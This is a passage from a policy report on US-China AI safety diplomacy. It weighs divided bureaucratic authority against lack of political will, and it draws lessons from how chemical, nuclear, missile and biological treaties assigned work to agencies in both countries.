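An agency tends to see the dangers it exists to prevent. The American benchmark of June 2026 covers only cyber abilities, while the CAC's filing tests mainly cover political content. Delegations from the bodies behind these tests could agree that AI is dangerous and still have no test in common.

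Asia Society describes a misunderstanding of this kind. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properly without access to it. A tester would find that obvious, but an American security official can easily hear it as a request for sensitive technology. Beijing, in turn, sees CAISI's close work with developers as a sign that the leading American companies are becoming part of the national security state.

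The two countries' published documents agree more than this suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 Chinese and American policy papers and company documents in April 2024, read them line by line in the original languages, and sorted the passages by type of risk. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Some of the strongest agreement was on ordinary matters, such as telling users how a system works. The collection had about twice as many Chinese documents as American, and the researchers settled doubtful cases by discussion instead of measuring how often two readers agreed.

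The study makes it unlikely that the two governments have incompatible ideas about risk. It provides less evidence about what happens once each government picks its delegation, because the agencies chosen determine which shared concerns are discussed.

### What a change of administration takes away

Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post of envoy for emerging technology, whose holder was one of the channel's American leaders, continued under Trump. Zhuang Rongwen, by contrast, has run the CAC since 2018. Chinese officials who remember the 2024 talks may now meet Americans who weren't there and may know little about them. Agencies can also lose this kind of experience without an election, as CAISI's quick succession of leaders in 2026 shows.

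The loss of institutional memory is hard to separate from a change in aims, because a new president replaces both the staff and the people who direct them. Siddiqui and colleagues found a good deal of continuity between the two administrations, including chip controls, the survival of the testing centre and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing. The biggest early change was in language, with Vice President Vance saying in 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

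If Trump's officials had wanted to continue the Geneva talks, they could have found the Chinese participants through the embassy. Inexperience would have slowed the officials down, but it does not explain why the two governments announced no new AI dialogue until May 2026, 16 months after Trump took office.

### The fight over chip controls

One agency's actions may also disrupt another's negotiations. The dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department in November 2026 looks at first like a clear example.

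Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, gives Chinese firms access to Nvidia's AI chips. It denies accusations that it also shipped advanced chips to China illegally. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) called his remarks an unusually public rebuke. "My deputy has been pushing this for months," he said, according to *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* (Financial Express). Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly resisted tighter limits.

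Three days later, Commerce issued a new rule. Overseas data centres with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify the final users of their chips, and chip sales to Singapore and four other countries need additional licences. Bessent left for Asia with Trump a few hours later. China's Commerce Ministry promised "countermeasures", according to *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* in Tom's Hardware.

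So an American department angered Beijing by issuing a rule just before talks about AI safety. But the official leading those talks had wanted the rule more than the department did. He had pressed for it for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), which judged that winning the argument strengthened his position before he met the Chinese. Until then, the disagreement in Washington had delayed the rule and kept it from causing friction with Beijing.

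The rule did not stop the summit either. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and Bessent afterwards played down his differences with Lutnick. On 20 November Bessent said the right chip restrictions were in place, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

The events of September 2025 fit the mechanism better. Bessent and He Lifeng had held successful talks in Madrid, and Trump and Xi had spoken by phone on 19 September. Ten days later BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. According to Reporter, Beijing blamed the surprise rule for the escalation that followed, in which China announced its rare-earth controls and Trump threatened additional tariffs of 100%. A Commerce bureau's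 action does seem to have damaged talks that the Treasury was leading. But China had an interest in blaming the rule, and its threats in August suggest that it was already preparing some of the escalation.

### Putnam's two-level game

The political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) why division at home can either hurt or help a negotiator. He argued that negotiators work on two levels at once. They bargain with each other over a text, and each needs the consent of people at home, who may be legislators, interest groups or government agencies. Putnam called the set of agreements that would get this consent a "win-set". Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

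Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a government may test a model before its release, and three American agencies must all agree to the number. The figures in this example are invented.

| Agency | Shortest period it accepts | Longest period it accepts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | 20 days | 60 days | Its classified tests take at least 20 days |
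| Economic department | 0 days | 40 days | Every day of delay costs developers money |
| Testing centre | 10 days | 30 days | Rushed tests are unreliable, and longer ones would tie up its staff |

Only a period of 20 to 30 days satisfies all three agencies, so that is the American win-set. If China accepts anything from 5 to 25 days but prefers 5, the two win-sets overlap between 20 and 25 days, and a deal is possible in that range.

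If the economic department alone decided for the United States, any testing period from 5 to 25 days would be possible, and China could hold out for 5. With the other two agencies involved, the American negotiator can truthfully say that the US government won't approve anything under 20 days. Divided authority therefore helps the president if he wants long tests.

Suppose that China accepts no more than 15 days. The economic department alone could still sign a deal, but the three agencies together could not, because their minimum is 20 days. If the intelligence agency raised its minimum to 35 days, the American win-set would be empty, because the testing centre accepts no more than 30, and no Chinese offer could succeed.

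The gain in bargaining strength depends on whether the other side believes the agencies can block a deal. Putnam expected that leaders who face no domestic pressure would bargain at a disadvantage, because they cannot credibly blame anyone at home for refusing a concession. This applies to Xi and, to some extent, to Trump. Asked about the chip dispute, Trump said that one view in his team was not to "insult China" and another was to do "what you have to do", and that he would let reporters know. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that he would decide and that no department had a veto.

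The other government can also exploit a division. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing had noticed the split in Trump's team and that Xi's team should negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier parts of it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Putnam's terms, China would be trying to enlarge the American win-set from outside.

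Putnam also described "involuntary defection," in which a leader makes a promise in good faith and then fails to get it carried out at home. The United States could do this with an AI agreement if it promised to hold back dangerous models and a court then ruled that export law did not let the government do so. A Chinese negotiator who foresaw this risk might offer less in return for the promise.

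Finally, a foreign demand can help one side in a domestic argument. Putnam's main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. In each government, a minority already wanted the step that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped it prevail. Similarly, Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push China to concentrate its AI testing in a few members of CnAISDA and give them more power, which Chinese testers would presumably welcome.

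### The case that will is missing

The rival explanation for the lack of a serious agreement is that the two governments do not want one. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Both governments hope to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence. Chatham House thinks effective rules may come only after a crisis.

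Trump's public statements support this. In late September 2026 he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, hours before meeting Xi, he told other heads of government that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "robust regulation", which would be a broader objection because it would also cover strict domestic rules.

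Beijing has also been unreceptive to a slowdown. When several heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry for its view. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state newspaper Global Times called the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on technology exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes, so Chinese officials had grounds for suspicion. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chinese AI experts again rejected a slowdown in December.

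The argument continues that leaders who want something can get their agencies to do it quickly. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. Trump and Xi agreed a truce on 30 October, and BIS formally suspended the rule on 10 November, six weeks after issuing it. In September 2026 Bessent, a negotiator, announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS belongs to Lutnick's department, not Bessent's, but it extended the suspension to match, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* reports. On this view, the incident channel has no known staff because neither president has cared enough to assign any, and bureaucratic confusion results from their indifference.

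This argument is strong for agreement C, the limit on training, which both leaders' positions seem to rule out. It is weaker for agreement A, the duty to warn, because Trump and Xi approved an incident channel in September, and a warning system involves neither global regulation nor a slowdown. Trump's position also varies with his audience. On the day of his Shenzhen speech, he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate rules for safety, according to Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), in *Trump*.

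The quick suspension of the Affiliates Rule is limited evidence of how fast an agency could start testing models, because BIS only had to stop enforcing a rule. Testing requires scientists, computers and the cooperation of developers, which a presidential order cannot supply in six weeks. Chatham House itself lists weak state capacity among the obstacles, noting that Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

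Rivalry therefore best explains why B and C are so far off. Divided authority better explains delays in carrying out small promises that both leaders have already made. A single bureaucratic reform in either country would probably not be enough to bring about a verified limit on training.

Sheehan's position makes the dispute less important. He believes that, at least for now, the two countries' domestic measures will do more for AI safety than any bilateral agreement. He doubts that either government will act because the other has promised to do the same, though he sees value in talks in which they share warnings and testing methods. If he is right, a failure to reach agreement B would do less harm than it appears, because each government could tighten its own testing without a promise from the other. But divided authority would still matter, because it hinders domestic testing too.

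### What the lapse of the Geneva talks can show

Asia Society's main evidence is the Geneva channel. It argues that the channel ended chiefly because diplomats and White House generalists ran it, without institutions that had both technical ability and power over frontier models. A lack of political will can also explain why the channel ended.

| What happened | If divided authority was the main cause | If lack of will was the main cause |
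|---|---|---|
| In May 2024 each side complained about the other's conduct | The delegations could not go into technical detail, so they repeated known positions | The complaints were the real disagreement |
| They held no second session in Biden's last eight months | No agency had the task of following up | Neither government thought another meeting worthwhile |
| In November 2024 the presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons | The promise needed no model testing and no power over companies | The promise cost neither side an advantage |
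| No new dialogue was announced until May 2026 | The new administration had lost the staff and the contacts | The new president had other priorities |

The participants' statements at the time favour the second explanation. Each government reported complaints about the other's conduct, and neither blamed a shortage of experts. But diplomats rarely admit that their own side was unprepared, so their silence is weak evidence.

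Two details count against Asia Society's bureaucratic explanation. The eight months without a second session came before the change of administration, so staff lost in that change cannot explain them. The talks also lapsed even though China had sent its main AI regulator. Still, the Chinese testing institutes did not attend, and it is unclear whether anyone from the American one did, which fits Asia Society's view.

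One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because too much changed at once. Within a few weeks, the United States got a new president, a new staff and a new attitude to AI safety. Judging how much the agencies mattered would require a second channel with the same leaders but better-equipped agencies.

### An observation that would separate the explanations

The incident channel could help test whether the obstacle is divided authority or a lack of political will. Suppose that Trump and Xi each named an office to run it, at the G20 summit in Miami or later, and set a date for a first exercise. If the offices then borrowed the people they needed and held the exercise on time, the obstacle had been a lack of will. If officials missed the date even though both presidents kept pressing, because they could not agree on who was allowed to pass on a developer's report or what counted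 as an incident, divided authority would be the better explanation.

Congress might give CAISI power over releases, and Beijing might give one institute a mandate to test frontier models. If the two bodies still had no contact a year later, the lack of a counterpart could not be the reason.

Either test requires a measure of the leaders' will that does not depend on the result. Otherwise an analyst could explain every failure by saying that the leaders had not wanted to succeed. Better evidence would be a sacrifice that a leader makes beforehand, such as budgeting for the channel or, in the American case, exempting safety testing with BAAI from export controls despite objections in Congress.

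## How do chemical, nuclear and biological agreements assign the work at home?

Older agreements on dangerous technology also needed diplomats, technical experts and enforcers from different departments. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for AI because it allows foreign inspectors into private factories in both the United States and China. It bans chemical weapons completely and had 193 member states in July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

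### What a national authority does

Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention must have a national authority, an office that serves as its contact point for other governments and for the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. According to the OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, this office need not carry out the treaty alone. The OPCW expects it to coordinate the police, customs officers, regulators and others who share the work. Under the treaty, each government decides which ministry houses the office and how the office gets the others to cooperate.

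A government can meet the requirement to name a national authority by sending a letter to The Hague. Passing laws that bind companies takes longer. In February 2006, almost nine years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 86% of its parties had a national authority, but only 35% had adopted all the laws and administrative measures the treaty requires. These OPCW figures appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first years of American inspections. If an AI agreement only asked each government to name a contact office, many governments might do so but give the office few powers.

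### From The Hague to an American factory gate

The State Department is the American national authority. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, deals with the companies.

The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 2 covers substances that can be one step away from a weapon but also have limited commercial uses. For most of them, inspectors may visit a plant site if one of its plants makes, processes or uses more than 10 metric tons in a year. Companies declare these activities to BIS, and the OPCW chooses sites to inspect from the declarations.

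If the OPCW chooses a Schedule 2 site, it must notify the State Department at least 48 hours before its team reaches the plant. The State Department then sends written notice to the owner and the operator, normally within six hours. Under its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends a separate notice asking whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing. If the company has not consented within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant.

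The company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", according to the U.S. Code's *Warrants* section. But refusal should not delay a routine visit for long, because the government can get a warrant without suspecting the company of anything. A judge must promptly issue one if the government shows, among other things, that the treaty is in force, that the site is subject to reporting and routine inspection, and that the visit has a purpose the U.S. Code allows.

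Congress also set rules for who takes part in inspections. Under the 1998 implementing act, now in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the State Department must authorise every inspection, and an FBI agent must accompany the inspectors on every visit to a private plant. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not attend. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection would not become a search for pollution or safety offences.

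BIS can send an advance team a day or two after the OPCW's notice. When the inspectors arrive, the company briefs them for up to three hours on its operations, layout and safety rules. They then tour the plant and compare its production records with its declaration. They may also interview staff and take samples. If they ask to see something the company would rather not show, the leader of the American escort team decides whether the request is reasonable.

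A company can also protect its trade secrets in simpler ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* suggests covering equipment, logging off computers and planning inspectors' routes to avoid sensitive areas. For repeat visits, the US government and the OPCW can agree in advance which areas, computers and records at a site are open to inspectors.

A Schedule 2 inspection lasts up to 96 hours unless both team leaders extend it. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with the escorts and the company, but they do not pass or fail the plant. The OPCW later sends a final report to the State Department. By 2006 companies reported an average cost of about $24,000 per inspection, less than half what BIS had predicted in 1999.

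The Defense and Energy Departments are responsible for inspections at their own sites. Defense also helped with visits to private plants, where BIS had the legal power to host inspectors but little experience of doing so. BIS borrowed escorts from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body whose predecessor had escorted Soviet missile inspectors. An American team usually had six to eight people from the two agencies, plus the FBI agent. In 2006, BIS planned to take over the escort work by the end of the year, using what its staff had learned. Borrowing escorts is a practical way to narrow a gap between expertise and authority, because the agency with the legal power can start work before it has experts of its own.

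By February 2006 BIS had hosted 67 inspections and said it had demonstrated full compliance at every site. In the first 18 months, American officials and inspectors sometimes disagreed about how much the treaty allowed the inspectors to see. BIS says better site tours and clearer guidance on where a plant begins and ends settled these disputes. This is BIS's assessment of its own work, though the OPCW did continue its inspections.

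### Why American industry was three years late

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. The treaty gave parties 30 days to submit their first declarations. The first declarations from American industry reached the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body, in March 2000, almost three years late. Inspectors first visited an American industrial site that May.

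Congress caused about half of the delay by taking 18 months after ratification to pass the implementing act. The act required the president to designate the State Department as the national authority, according to the U.S. Code's *Designation of United States National Authority* section. A "bureaucratic turf battle" between the State and Commerce departments over their roles then held up action for six months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*.

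President Clinton ended the fight on 25 June 1999 with Executive Order 13128. The order had the State Department coordinate a group that included the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments. It also gave Commerce the power to write regulations and obtain warrants, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). Commerce published its first working rules on 30 December 1999.

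The Arms Control Association pointed out that the United States was ahead of every other party in destroying its chemical weapons while it was breaking the treaty's rules on industry. The army could destroy weapons under orders, but companies had no duty to declare their chemicals until a statute and regulations created one.

The implementing act also took back part of what American negotiators had promised by letting the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the treaty does not contain. The Senate consented to the treaty on the condition that no sample taken in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. Other governments could copy both restrictions. A statute on AI could similarly give inspectors access to a data centre but let a president refuse their requests to see something important.

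### One ministry in China

China gives most of the work under the Chemical Weapons Convention to its industry ministry, MIIT, which is the national authority for the treaty and also regulates the companies. In *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, an official report on how China carries out the treaty, MIIT says it gives this work a separate budget and includes it in the ministry's performance targets. The foreign and defence ministries belong to an inter-ministry meeting on the treaty. That meeting held its seventh plenary session in May 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Inter-Ministerial Joint Meeting on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

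China's State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, and the chemical industry ministry added detailed rules on 10 March 1997, the month before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, according to ChemLinked, a trade publication. The government abolished that ministry a year later, but the legal duties remained in force, and the work eventually passed to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

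MIIT's rules, in force since January 2019, give local offices much of the daily work. Companies report their chemicals through MIIT's data system. For all but the most dangerous category, provincial offices check the figures before sending them to Beijing. If a site is large enough for the OPCW to inspect, the company must supply records, answer questions, help with sampling and give the inspectors somewhere to work. Local officials arrange transport and security.

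A company in China that refuses an inspection faces a warning and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, roughly $4,000. The fine would do little to deter a large chemical company, but MIIT can apply more pressure through licensing. Producers of most of the controlled chemicals need a special five-year licence, and to get or renew one, a company must show that it can meet the treaty's requirements. American law relies more on warrants and penalties after a refusal.

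China told the OPCW's Executive Council in July 2025 that it had received more than 500 industry inspections (China 2025). This shows that Chinese ministries can cooperate with foreign inspectors over a long period once one ministry has clear responsibility, despite the fragmented bargaining that scholars describe in Chinese politics. The number doesn't prove that China's system works better than the American one, because China has the world's largest chemical industry.

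### Five American agencies and one nuclear protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses "safeguards", mainly inspections and accounting, to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China volunteered to accept some. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that inspectors had missed, the IAEA drew up a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice.

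The United States signed its version on 12 June 1998 and divided the work according to who already supervised a site:

| Agency | Main duties under the US Additional Protocol |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Commercial reactors and other sites that need a nuclear licence |
| Energy Department | Its own laboratories and nuclear sites; technical support |
| Commerce Department (BIS) | Other private companies, such as makers of specialised nuclear equipment |
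| Defense Department | Its own sites; help in protecting military secrets elsewhere |
| State Department | Relations with the IAEA and coordination |

A reactor operator deals mainly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which already knows the plant, and a factory that makes parts for uranium enrichment deals with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies report on forms shared by the NRC and the Commerce Department, so the United States can send the International Atomic Energy Agency one national declaration even though several agencies collect the information.

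The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, more than ten and a half years after the United States signed it. President Bush sent it to the Senate in May 2002, and the Senate consented in March 2004. Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006. Bush divided the powers among the agencies by executive order in February 2008, and the Commerce Department published its rules that October.

The five agencies had little reason to hurry. Everybody knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors could not discover a secret American bomb programme. Washington joined mainly to encourage other countries to join, and it kept the right to exclude activities of direct importance to national security. The protocol set no deadline for the United States. Much of the delay before Congress passed the act was in the White House and the Senate, and the agencies then needed about two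 years to put the act into effect.

China signed its Additional Protocol on 31 December 1998 and brought it into force on 28 March 2002, before any of the other four nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. China could finish sooner partly because its protocol is much narrower than the American one and mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

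The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the IAEA and controls nuclear material. It belongs to the state administration for defence industry, which MIIT oversees. A separate nuclear safety regulator in the environment ministry licenses and inspects civilian plants. China Daily published a list of regulations with a November 2025 government white paper, and it includes rules on controlling nuclear materials and on safeguards for nuclear trade. As with chemicals, China relies mostly on regulations from the State Council, its cabinet, which can issue them without a vote in the legislature.

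### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

For almost three decades, one American agency had both nuclear expertise and authority over nuclear technology. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the weapons programme and nuclear research. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the Commission both to encourage the new industry and to regulate its safety. The Commission had the country's best nuclear scientists and could refuse a licence.

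The Atomic Energy Commission wanted utilities to buy reactors, but every strict safety rule made them more expensive. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the Commission had not properly carried out a new environmental law when it licensed the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. At hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, some of the Commission's own specialists doubted that the systems would work as promised, and critics accused its managers of playing down these doubts.

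In October 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, promotion and the weapons laboratories. That administration became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Safety was one motive for the split, but after the 1973 oil embargo the White House also wanted a single agency for all energy research. Congress gave the NRC a research office so that it would not have to depend on the agency promoting nuclear power for its science.

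The case shows the risk of closing the gap in AI simply by giving one body all the knowledge and power. The US Commerce Department and China's MIIT both want their AI industries to grow. A conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it does less harm under the chemical treaty, because OPCW inspectors judge whether the declarations are correct. BIS can therefore openly try to limit disruption to companies. Under agreement B, which requires tests before release, a domestic agency would judge whether a model was too dangerous. If the agency's minister also had to report higher AI exports every year, its test results would be hard to trust at home and even harder to trust in the other country.

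### Missile inspectors in seven months

The United States built a new inspection agency much faster for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. President Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's bases.

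Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, and the Defense Department established it on 26 January. Its first director was Roland Lajoie, an army general who had served as an attaché in Moscow. The agency started with a few dozen people and grew into the hundreds. Its deputy directors came from the State Department, the FBI and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so other departments helped run it from the start.

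The treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and the first American team began work in the Soviet Union on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing. American teams made more than 100 inspections in the first two months, and the two sides made several hundred more before inspections ended in 2001. The agency also escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States, including those who kept a permanent watch outside a missile contractor's plant in Magna, Utah.

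The missile treaty let each side check the other's declared missile sites only between 30 and 90 days after it took effect. If the American agency had not been ready, the United States would have lost its best chance to check the Soviet figures. The chemical treaty also set a deadline, but American delay mainly hurt other countries, whose factories were inspected while American ones were not. By 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security was complaining that other countries' late declarations put compliant countries at a competitive disadvantage.

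Lajoie's agency also had an easier job than BIS. Most of the sites belonged to the armed forces, which had to obey orders, and the one major private plant did Pentagon work. The inspectors looked for large objects of known dimensions. The Defense Department could transfer officers who spoke Russian and knew Soviet missiles. A government that wanted AI inspectors in seven months would have to hire many of them from the companies they would inspect.

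The agency later took on other treaties, including the chemical weapons treaty. In October 1998 the Pentagon merged it with two other bodies to form the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which lent escorts to BIS. The staff and their experience therefore carried over to the new agency.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lost its independence soon afterwards. Congress had created it in 1961 to give the president advice on arms control from outside the military and the State Department. It negotiated treaties, studied how to verify them and reported on violations. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought that it duplicated the State Department's work. In April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton agreed to merge the agency with the department.

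The budget law of October 1998 contained both the merger and the implementing act for the chemical treaty. The agency closed on 1 April 1999, while the State and Commerce departments were still fighting over that treaty. The merger removed a body that specialised in such questions, though nobody has shown that this prolonged the fight. Critics also feared that diplomats would go easier on violations by countries they needed for other purposes. Congress shared some of this concern and soon required the State Department to have an assistant secretary for verification and compliance. A specialist AI agency could be closed in a similar way if its survival depended on one president's bargain with the Senate.

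### Pathogens and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A handful of staff in Geneva help the parties with meetings and reports, whereas the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, employs several hundred people. Governments have promised to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but the promise is not legally binding and many do not keep it. A country that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto an investigation.

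The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters thought that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. Both arguments would come up again in any negotiation on AI inspections, because a small group can work on biology or AI in an ordinary building, and most such work is legitimate.

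American law is much stricter than the convention. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail, and Congress responded with controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people. A law of June 2002 then required laboratories to register even if they only possessed certain pathogens and toxins, known as "select agents". The law gave the health and agriculture departments 180 days to write interim rules. The departments published them a few days late, in December, and the rules took effect in February 2003.

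The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, oversees biological agents that threaten people. The Agriculture Department's animal and plant inspection service oversees those that threaten livestock and crops. Some agents, such as anthrax, threaten both people and animals, and a laboratory that has them can deal with either agency. Both agencies use the same application forms, and both can suspend a laboratory's registration. The FBI checks the people who want access to the agents.

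China divides the work similarly. Under regulations from 2004, the health authorities are responsible for laboratories that handle human pathogens, and the agriculture authorities for those that handle animal pathogens. A biosecurity law in force since April 2021 adds a national mechanism to coordinate these and other authorities. The two countries' agencies are therefore more alike in biology than in AI, although the convention gives them no inspections to carry out together.

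The American rules have had serious failures. In 2015 officials discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories, believing it was dead. The CDC and the Agriculture Department also run high-security laboratories, and they arranged to inspect each other's. But in 2017 Congress's auditors still found that the programme was not fully independent of the laboratories it regulated. The Atomic Energy Commission had a worse form of this problem, and a government that both built and tested frontier models would have it too.

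### What the successful arrangements had in common

The times in the table run from signature, or from enactment for the pathogen rules, to the end point in the last column. They are only a rough comparison because the end points differ and the treaties required very different amounts of work.

| Arrangement | Lead body | Technical body | Enforcing body | Years to become operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
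| Chemical treaty, US | State Department | BIS, at first with Pentagon escorts | BIS, with court warrants | 7.3, to the first industry inspection |
| Chemical treaty, China | MIIT | MIIT and provincial offices | MIIT and provincial offices | 4.2, to working rules |
| Additional Protocol, US | State Department | Energy Department and NRC | NRC and BIS; Energy and Defense at their own sites | 10.6, to entry into force |
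| Additional Protocol, China | Atomic Energy Authority | Atomic Energy Authority | Atomic Energy Authority | 3.2, to entry into force |
| INF Treaty, US | Defense Department | On-Site Inspection Agency | Defense Department | 0.6, to the first inspection |
| Biological treaty, US | State Department | No treaty inspectors | Justice Department | 18, to a specific criminal law; no inspections |
| Pathogen rules, US | Health and agriculture departments | CDC and agriculture inspectors | Both departments, with FBI checks | 0.7, to working rules |

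Dividing the work among many agencies did not by itself make an arrangement fail. Five American agencies carry out the Additional Protocol, and four took part in the early chemical inspections. The chemical work stalled while two departments disputed who was in charge, and it resumed within months of Clinton's order. Two agencies lead on the pathogen rules, but the law either assigns each laboratory to one of them or lets the laboratory choose, so neither agency has to wait for the other.

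OPCW figures from 2006 show that a lead agency also needed legal powers. BIS could not enter a plant or demand a declaration until Congress and the president gave the Commerce Department the authority. China needed a legal basis too, although the State Council could provide one much more quickly. The INF Treaty is an exception because it mostly required action by the government itself.

Deadlines helped when missing them had consequences. The United States was ready for the INF inspections because it wanted to see Soviet missiles, and Congress could hold the health and agriculture departments accountable if they ignored its 180-day deadline. The chemical treaty's 30-day deadline had little effect on Washington. This suggests that an AI agreement should link each government's right to receive information to its own readiness to supply it.

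### Where AI is different

Most chemical companies are private too, so private ownership alone doesn't make AI a new problem. The greater difference is in government expertise. Governments had made chemical weapons for decades, and their chemists knew which substances and reactions to worry about. BIS could borrow escorts from the Pentagon and chemists from the Defense and Energy departments. Officials have no comparable experience building frontier models, so an AI inspector might have to ask the developer to explain what the evidence means.

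Software is also easier to copy than a missile or a tank of chemicals. An inspector can measure how much of a precursor has left a factory, but someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors who find one copy learn little about whether others exist. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and no later inspection could undo that. Pathogens are the closest parallel because they reproduce, which is why American pathogen rules depend less on quantities than on who has access. AI chips, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count, so agreement C, the limit on training, could borrow more from the chemical and missile treaties than agreement B could.

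The speed at which AI changes may be the hardest difference to deal with. The Chemical Weapons Convention had been in effect for 22 years when its parties first changed its schedules, in November 2019, following an attack in England with a nerve agent that the schedules did not name. AI developers can release several generations of models in the time the United States took to bring the Additional Protocol into force. A statute could safely fix who has the power to inspect or test, but a fixed list of dangerous abilities would soon be out of date. Some technical body would need authority to revise the list, perhaps every year, as China's cybersecurity standards committee already does with its non-binding list of AI risks.

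## How have US and Chinese agencies carried out narrower arrangements?

The United States and China also have bilateral agreements on much narrower subjects than the multilateral weapons treaties, and specialist agencies usually carry these out directly with their foreign counterparts. Agreements on auditing and aircraft have led to inspections and certificates that outsiders can check. Agreements on cybercrime and encounters at sea have mostly led to meetings, even though ministers ran the cybercrime agreement and the armed forces run the one on encounters at sea.

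### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must publish accounts that an outside auditor has checked. In 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. The board is a nonprofit corporation, but it can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing these companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, oversees the board.

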